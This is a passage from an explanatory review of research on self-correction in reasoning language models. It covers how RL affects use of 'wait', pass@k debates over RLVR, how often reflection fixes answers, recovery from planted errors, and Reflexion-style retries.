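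Whether reinforcement learning makes a model write "wait" more often depends on the training recipe. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO and no KL penalty, the rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value. In the released training run, it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. Sampling settings also affect the rate. At a lower temperature, the final OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

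Only one zero-RL run introduced the word "wait", and it started from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model, General-Reasoner, wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. They can't confirm this because it isn't clear whether those data contained reasoning traces. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the same recipe fell just below the threshold.

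The study doesn't cover runs as large as R1-Zero. Most of its comparisons are also observational, since the models differ in data and training recipe as well as in their use of "wait." For R1-Zero, the more direct evidence is that its base model already used the word.

### A word and an ability

Writing "wait" doesn't prove that a model has found an error, nor is the word necessary for correcting one. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter base model partly illustrates the second point. It rarely writes the word, at 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, but in Essential AI's tests it could recover from some mistakes after the researchers wrote "Wait," for it.

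Kou and colleagues also showed that a model can become more accurate while it stops writing "Wait." They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with the word, and the model began to write it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it wrote the word zero times in 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word disappeared just as thoroughly when they raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens. This makes it less likely that training had only favored brevity, which was a possible explanation because nearly half the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the lower limit and received no reward.

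This model didn't need the word "Wait" to improve, presumably because it had learned to open sentences with it without learning to do anything useful next. That doesn't show whether the model got better at correcting itself or just made fewer mistakes.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning tied the word "wait" more closely to errors in OLMo-3. Kou and colleagues took correct partial solutions, planted an arithmetic error in a copy of each, and had the model continue both versions. They checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences.

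| OLMo-3 7B | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after a planted error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.77 | 1.29 |

Sensitivity comes from signal detection theory:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. It is zero if the word is equally common after errors and after correct steps. Kou and colleagues had predicted that heavy use would weaken the link to errors, and the opposite happened. False alarms rose too, but less than hits did.

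Even after training, a "wait" is weak evidence that the step before it is wrong. If one step in ten contained an error, about 21% of the base model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with about 24% of the trained model's. The test also uses planted errors, which models can notice much more easily than their own, as the sudoku and multiplication experiments showed. It records only whether the model writes "wait," not whether it corrects the error.

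Actual revisions may have become more common as well. A panel of annotators labeled 60 sentences from the base model and from late in training, and the estimated share that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. With so few sentences, the later figure could be from 4% to 36%. Two language models also judged the same sentences, and by the labels of one of them the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, which is a reason to distrust studies that rely on such judges to measure reflection.

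 In OLMo-3, the habit came from the training data, but reinforcement learning made it a better signal of errors.

### New ability or better odds?

The argument about "wait" belongs to a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

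$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Tries | Base: A | Base: B | Base: average | Trained: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on one try, but the base model can solve more problems if it gets enough tries.

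In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few tries, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of tries reached the tens or hundreds. This held across math, programming and visual reasoning. On one science and math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. The base models also assigned reasonably high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes good solutions easier to sample but doesn't add new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can.

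They also gave the base model 2,048 tries at the hardest competition problems and found long, reflective chains of thought among its correct answers. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a rare kind of success common. This is very useful in practice, because users usually see one answer and couldn't pick the right one out of 256.

### Lucky answers

A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an answer as a success only if its chain of thought was also correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checked each chain several times.

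By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The 2025 result matters more because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on the benchmark where the base had led by 9 points in the study by Yue and colleagues.

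Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of chains that are correct, $\alpha$ the chance that a correct chain gives the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that a flawed one does, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct chains and }\ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed ones.}$$

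If 30% of a model's chains are correct, and correct chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while flawed ones do so 20% of the time, the average advantage (reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation) is about +1.00 for correct chains and −0.43 for flawed ones. Training therefore favors correct reasoning on average, even though it rewards some flawed chains that happen to reach the right answer. But this makes correct chains more frequent only when the model already writes some, which is compatible with what Yue and colleagues claim.

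Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' advantage, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues read the chains behind rare successes on GSM8K and found a valid one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they found valid chains for five of six problems and four of six. The samples are small, but the base models also caught up in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works. The automatic checker that Wen and colleagues used might also favor the style of reasoning-trained models, though they checked some of its results by hand.

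### Problems the base model never solves

A solution that the model never samples can't earn a reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight samples has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. *The Invisible Leash*, a 2025 paper by Fang Wu and colleagues, is named for this dependence on the base model. However, training on one problem can make another easier, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

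More training might therefore extend what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues cite two 2025 projects as evidence. ProRL trained for unusually long and found new reasoning patterns, though with some loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron reported significant gains with up to 1,024 tries, including a lasting lead on recent programming problems. The ProRL researchers speculated that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped too soon.

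Longer training on a narrow set of problems can instead reduce the share of problems a model solves when given many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 math problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

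Their explanation is that most training goes to problems the model can already solve. One success in eight samples suggests a success rate of around 1/8, which would put pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favors, which can eliminate rare solutions to other problems.

A fall in the total number of solvable problems can also hide gains. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, so training could only make wrong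 outputs less probable. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks.

They then built Bayesian Boundary Gating, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

| Tries | Base model | Ordinary GRPO | Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
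| 64 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 94.8 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |

The method gives up some accuracy on the first try to avoid losing solutions later. Its gains over the base model at 256 tries are tiny here and on two other benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it reached 63.3% against the base model's 53.3%, but that is a difference of only three problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes most of its method's advantage to preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve, based on tests of one model family on two math benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum for the hardest problems, where ordinary RLVR has no successes to reinforce. The 2026 results make the base model's abilities look less like a fixed limit than Yue and colleagues suggested, though ordinary RLVR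 often fails to exceed them.

Studies of the networks' internal activity provide evidence for both answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that have no detectable role in reasoning at the first few checkpoints but a clear one by the end of training, and interprets them as new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The second finding bears more directly on self-correction, because it suggests that a model may become more accurate without getting better at recognizing its mistakes.

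## Does reflection inside a long chain of thought fix mistakes?

A reasoning model often reaches an answer well before it stops writing. On the apple problem, it might get 27, recheck the sum and get 9, then get 9 again on two more checks. Comparing the first and last answers is a fairly direct way to measure the effect of the checking.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, made this comparison for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model on five sets of math problems and used a language model to mark every line that stated a candidate answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they checked. The researchers defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. They called it confirmatory if the answer stayed the same and corrective if a wrong answer became right.

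More than 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and in most cases under 2% corrected one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is. Most first answers were right, so there was nothing to correct. Models also often repeat their answers. Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged nine candidate answers per problem on MATH-500. If the first of nine is wrong and the other eight are right, only one of the eight reflections counts as corrective, even though the model fixed its answer.

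The change in accuracy is more informative. The table shows the percentage of first and final answers that were right.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 → 82.1 | 72.7 → 80.3 | 92.2 → 97.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 73.5 | 90.9 → 93.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6 → 90.0 | 78.4 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 98.4 |

On balance, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1) corrected about two-thirds of its wrong first answers on MATH-500, a fifth on Olympiad Bench and almost none on AIME 2024. The MATH-500 figure may be inflated, because if the marking model mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the real answer that follows looks like a correction. About 6% of the marks were wrong, while only about 5% of R1-0528's first answers were wrong, so marking errors could account for much of the gain. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*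 (2025) reports that when the original DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

*REIN* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reflect and to abstain when unsure, and its net gain was similarly small. Reflection fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts but made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong, which added 60 correct answers overall, or 1.9 percentage points.

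### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' design misses any correction that a model makes before its first candidate answer. If a model writes "23 − 20 = 4," corrects the mistake, and then gets 9, they would record only that its first answer was right. Their study also covers only mathematics, not planning or tool use.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in the chain. They had GPT-4o label more than a million chains, mostly from small models at various stages of reinforcement learning, and found such changes in 6.3% of them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B's math solutions, chains with a change of approach were right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the others. Much of this 18-point gap arises because models change approach more often on harder problems. When the comparison controls for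 the problem, the gap shrinks to about 8 points. Even that doesn't prove that changing approach does harm, since a model has more reason to do it when its first approach is failing.

They also told the model to reconsider and answer again, which raised its math accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. By their counts, this fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and broke about 23% of the right ones. At those rates, a model that starts above 50% would lose accuracy.

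*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a chain still reaches the right answer after at least one detected failure. On some tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the study classes as pattern matching, ordinary models recovered more often. On two benchmarks with images, recovery rates were similar, but reasoning models did better because they made fewer logical errors in the first place.

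### What models learn from reflective examples

Training on long, reflective solutions helps a lot, which is odd if reflection changes so few answers. To investigate, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on solutions from Qwen3-8B. They made six datasets by cutting the solutions off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and having Qwen3-8B write a final answer from there. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest solutions covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

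Training on solutions with six candidate answers instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and the text after the first answer accounted for 0.3. When the training solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, reflection contributed more, accounting for 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained. Kang and colleagues suggest that seeing several routes to the same answer teaches a model more about solving problems.

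However, these examples weren't good lessons in correction, because every solution had to state the right answer more than six times and most of the reflections just confirmed it. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, varying the share of examples that contained a real correction from 0 to 100%. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5 and 6% in one model and around 4% in the other, with no upward trend. This agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found about imitating corrections.

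Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two open math models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it. Almost all of the rise in accuracy came from better first answers. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models had already trained on long chains of thought, so the comparison doesn't show how reinforcement learning affects a model that hasn't.

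### Overthinking and early stopping

Researchers say a model is overthinking when it keeps reasoning after the extra text has stopped helping. One remedy is to stop the model at its first answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and another to predict from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help. If the second model predicted that it was, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate.

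| Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 84.7% | 15,125 |
| Stop at the first candidate | 80.9% | 10,601 |
| Stop at the first or third | 81.8% | 11,414 |

The reflections are inefficient but not useless. The more selective version saves 24.5% of the tokens but lowers accuracy by 2.9 points, which means about a fifth more wrong answers (18.2% instead of 15.3%). More cautious settings saved 12% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 1 point.

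Models may overthink partly because they start with a bad guess. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, made three reasoning models answer questions immediately, 64 times each, and compared these guesses with the answers the models reached by reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 guessed 2 when answering immediately, but reached 3 by reasoning and kept rechecking it. In three of the study's datasets, chains of thought were 21 to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the reasoned answer.

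Dang and colleagues tested whether the guess causes the extra checking by deleting the question from a 14-billion-parameter model's input as soon as the model reached an answer. The model could keep reasoning, but only from its own text. It wrote 31 to 53% less after that point, and its accuracy stayed about the same. The risk is that a model that misread the question can't discover the mistake once the question is gone.

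### Recovering from a planted mistake

Finding and labeling every error in a natural chain of thought is hard, so many researchers plant one and see whether the model recovers. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, and the first model continued as if it had written the error itself. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, noticed that the rate in the problem was 1.2, and corrected itself.

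| Model | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, normal | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely, which is good evidence that it can correct at least this kind of error without help. QwQ's ability to recover was more fragile. QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 24.0% when another model had written the opening, apparently because the unfamiliar style kept it from checking its own work as it usually does.

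A misleading start can be harder for a model to recover from than a wrong number. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 53 competition problems, giving them a flawed first step for each problem that two smaller models had failed to recover from. These steps averaged 1,355 tokens. Most of the eight models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the flawed step than without it, a loss of only two to six answers out of 53. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower.

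Liao and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they gave models a nearly complete solution and changed its result by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, got 94.8% of the problems right with the unaltered solution and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

Whole passages of bad reasoning do even more damage. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had also learned from R1. When asked, most of the models could tell that a chain of thought addressed a different question. But when the same text appeared at the start of their own reasoning, they tended to continue it, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures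 on short irrelevant openings. In 29, the model stopped to re-examine its work but checked details of the wrong problem without noticing the mismatch.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted text helped most when the text was a wrong solution or solved a slightly different problem, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points. Even then, accuracy was at most about half of what the models achieved from scratch.

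### Why a model's own mistakes are different

Planted mistakes are often easier to catch than real ones, as Wu and colleagues found with multiplication and sudoku. This may be because planted mistakes stand out as unlikely steps. Real errors also tend to occur on problems that are hard for the model, whereas researchers can plant errors in easy ones too.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared planted and natural errors in the same models. They planted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning. With these errors, three models derived from R1 reached a wrong result in their chain of thought but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of all cases on GSM8K. Without planted errors, these models gave the right final answer after about 7 to 11% of their wrong chains on GSM8K, by the paper's counts. This second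 figure leaves out errors that the models fixed while still reasoning, so it isn't a complete measure of self-correction.

A model may also fail to use what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is the model's own:

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

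A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. These models evidently knew enough to fix many of the planted errors. But Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these. Lack of knowledge may therefore be the larger problem for real errors, and a reminder to check can't provide the missing knowledge.

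Problem difficulty affects how often a model recovers even from planted errors. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered numbers in solutions that Gemma-2-9B had completed correctly. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. High recovery rates on GSM8K are therefore a poor guide to recovery on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

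Planted errors aren't always easier to fix, though. They can be written in a style unfamiliar to the model, as they were for QwQ, and Liao and colleagues chose first steps because they were hard to recover from.

### Starting over or carrying on

Chains that fail on their own also tend to go wrong early. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 484 failed solutions to hard math problems. In 89% of them, the model made a wrong assumption or an unjustified leap that its later checks didn't correct. The share was 80% for gpt-oss-120b, the largest model in the study. These percentages don't show how often models recover from such mistakes, because the sample contains only failures.

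In a second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues cut failed chains at different points and had the models continue from there. With gpt-oss-20b, 17.5% of the new continuations reached the right answer when they cut the chain just before the suspected mistake, compared with 6.7% when they kept the mistake and restarted from one of the model's later checks. The smaller models showed the same pattern. So removing the mistake works better than leaving it in and relying on the model to correct it later. But this requires finding the mistake, and an automatic restart method had mixed results. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 64.5% to 69.1% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 80.6% to 79.2%.

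Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, go further and argue that models should discard every solution after the first. They tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 and excluded cases where the first and later solutions were both right. In the remaining cases, later solutions turned right answers into wrong ones 15.5% of the time and fixed wrong ones 5.4% of the time. Kang and colleagues found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same test. The results may differ because a model can write a wrong alternative and still return to its first answer at the end. A count of wrong alternatives includes such cases, but they don't lower the final score.

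None of these recovery experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Developers of closed models generally don't let outsiders insert text into the chain of thought, as Liao and colleagues explain. Even the November 2026 study *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* used four older open models without reasoning training. Its main finding is that these models mostly fail to notice their errors as they write. They responded when the researchers inserted expressions of doubt, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error had been located for them.

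## What changes when the model is told that it failed?

To correct an answer, a model has to notice that the answer is wrong and then find a better one. A program can often detect the error by running the code, evaluating the equation or checking whether an agent has finished its task. It then reports success or failure, but the model still has to work out what went wrong.

### Fail, write a note, try again

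In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built agents that learn from being told they failed. If an agent fails a task, it writes a note about what went wrong. The environment resets, and the agent starts over with up to three of its latest notes in the prompt. Its parameters don't change, so it learns only through the notes.

One test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote a note saying that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second try, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and turned on the lamp. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, since the agent succeeded without changing the order of the steps.

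Agents that retried with notes completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds, a success rate 22 percentage points above that of agents that retried without notes. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the notes brought no significant gain, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four tries.

They also separated checking from reflecting, using GPT-4 and 50 hard programming problems in Rust. The checks were tests that the model wrote itself.

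| Model's own tests | Written reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection helped only when tests showed which programs needed fixing. Without tests, the model also edited programs that worked. Each of these differences was only four problems, though. Bad tests can undo the benefit. On a set of short Python exercises, 16% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

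### What a failure signal is worth

With a reliable failure signal, the model retries only its wrong answers, so it can't break a right one. If its first accuracy is $a$ and it fixes a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers, its accuracy becomes

$$a'=a+(1-a)f.$$

If the model retries only the answers it is told are wrong, its accuracy can't fall below its starting accuracy, $a$. A model that starts at 60% and fixes one failure in ten rises to 64%. Without the signal, the model can also change right answers to wrong ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports such losses on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection was often harmful when at least half of the model's candidate answers were already right.

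Telling a model that it failed also gives it a little information about the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it rules one out. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) found that merely telling a model to retry improved its exam scores, and suggests that the model may have switched to its second most likely answer. Reflections with explanations or instructions helped more, but they also indirectly guided the model toward the right answer.

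Huang and colleagues' objection still applies if the signal comes from an answer key, because someone who has the key doesn't need the model. It doesn't apply when a program can check an answer without being given a solution, as with sudoku or code that has a good set of tests.

### Rewarding only the reflection

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) trained models to write more useful reflections. After a failure, the model writes an explanation of what went wrong and then tries the problem again. If the second answer is right, GRPO rewards the reflection's tokens. The tokens of both answers have an advantage of zero, so training never directly reinforces a right answer.

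The experiments used two tasks. In function calling, the model has to choose a software tool and fill in its parameters, and a program compares the model's call with the known correct one. In Countdown, the model has to combine three or four numbers into an equation with a given result. With 4, 73, 4 and 23, for example, it can reach 76 by writing (4 × 23 − 73) × 4. A program can check the equation without an answer key.

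| Task and model | First try | After retry | First try, trained | After retry, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, Qwen-2-1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Function calling, Qwen-2-7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Function calling, Qwen-2-72B | 73.7% | 76.6% | – | – |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
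| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 17.8% |

After a retry, the trained 7-billion-parameter model slightly outperforms an untrained model ten times larger on function calling. Because only the smaller model was trained on this narrow task, the result is stronger evidence for the value of such training than for the value of reflection. The larger model was still ahead on the first try.

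The trained models correct a larger share of their failures. The share rose from 9% to 18% for Qwen-2-7B, and from 4% to 16% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown. But a model that has become better at a task will also succeed more often if it simply tries again.

All the trained models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Bensal and colleagues found that even smaller models had very little capacity to answer or reflect, and that Llama-3.2-3B couldn't learn to correct itself on function calling.

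### What would a plain second try score?

Bensal and colleagues don't report how often the models would have succeeded on a second try without a reflection, but their figures put an upper limit on it. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that it fails first and then succeeds is $p(1-p)$. Averaged over all problems, this is at most $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy on the first try. The average reaches this limit when every problem is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest, a plain retry adds nothing.

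For Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a plain retry could add at most 5.6 points before training and 22.7 after. The measured gains were 4.2 and 10.1 points. Only Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown gained more than its limit, by 0.2 points before training and 1.0 after. For every other model, the reflection may have contributed nothing to the retry. It may also have helped, because problems differ in difficulty, which would keep the gain from a plain retry below the limit.

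*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison that had been missing for Reflexion, between agents that start over with their notes after a failure and agents that start over with no memory of earlier tries. Agents had up to six tries at each task and stopped at the first success. The tasks came from WebShop and from MiniWoB, a set of small exercises in operating a web page.

| Task and model | Plain retries | Reflexion |
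|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% |

Reflexion helped in four settings and hurt in two. GPT-5.4 nano gained 16 points on WebShop, where the 2023 agents had made no progress. That gain is clearly more than chance, with a 95% interval from 8 to 25 points. Both methods had the same number of tries, but Reflexion needs additional model calls to write its notes.

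Bai and colleagues also repeated two of the 2023 experiments with GPT-4o-mini. On ALFWorld, agents with notes solved 76.1% of the tasks in six tries, compared with 74.6% for agents without notes, an advantage of 1.5 points, down from 22 in the original experiment. On HotpotQA, agents without notes did slightly better, at 50% compared with 49%. They solved 14 of the 64 questions they first got wrong, whereas Shinn and colleagues had reported that agents retrying without notes solved none.

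A note can do harm by committing the agent to a mistaken explanation. On ALFWorld, 15 tasks were solvable only with notes and 13 only without them. Agents did best, at 81.3%, when Bai and colleagues hid the notes on a random quarter of the retries. The researchers then asked the model to divide its remaining tries among several explanations of the failure. After one failed purchase of makeup, with five tries left, the model assigned three to a different product, two to rechecking the options for the same product and none to repeating the purchase. The next try succeeded. This method beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

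### Why do first tries improve?

The largest change in Bensal and colleagues' results is in first tries, before the model has written any reflection. Their tests give little support to their suggestion that training on reflections improves reasoning in general. On four general benchmarks, most scores changed by less than a point, and Qwen-2.5-7B lost about two points on both GSM8K and MATH.

The models more likely learned something about the particular task. A model uses the same parameters to write reflections and answers, so rewarding one can change the other, just as rewarding only second answers improved first answers in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. A successful reflection on Countdown might contain a reminder to use only the given numbers, which would help on every problem. The model could also work out the answer inside the reflection, since the reward doesn't prevent this, and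 training would then reward ordinary problem-solving.

The errors fit this explanation. The share of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's first answers on Countdown that used forbidden numbers fell from 73.7% to 34.3% after training. The share that were valid equations with the right numbers rose from 20% to 65%. Among these, the share that hit the target rose from 29% to 54%, so the model learned more than the rules. Strangely, Qwen-2.5-7B almost stopped missing the target but used forbidden numbers more often (55.6% of answers, up from 39.1%), even though such equations never count as right.

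Other methods deliberately train the first try. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Taiwei Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model try, reflect and retry, and they reward all three steps. They then train it to produce each successful second attempt from the original task alone. They tested Qwen3-4B without reflections on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle whose rules the model had to discover for itself. Its average reward was 0.87, compared with 0.06 after ordinary reinforcement learning. When they replaced the reflection in training with a record of the failed attempt and a general instruction to do better, it reached 0.59, so most of the gain on Sokoban came from retrying with the failed attempt in view and learning from the successes. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, this version scored only 0.60, compared with 0.86 for ordinary reinforcement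 learning and 0.94 for the full method.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes an even looser method, which trains on the model's retrospective comments without requiring a successful retry.

### Restarting from the mistake

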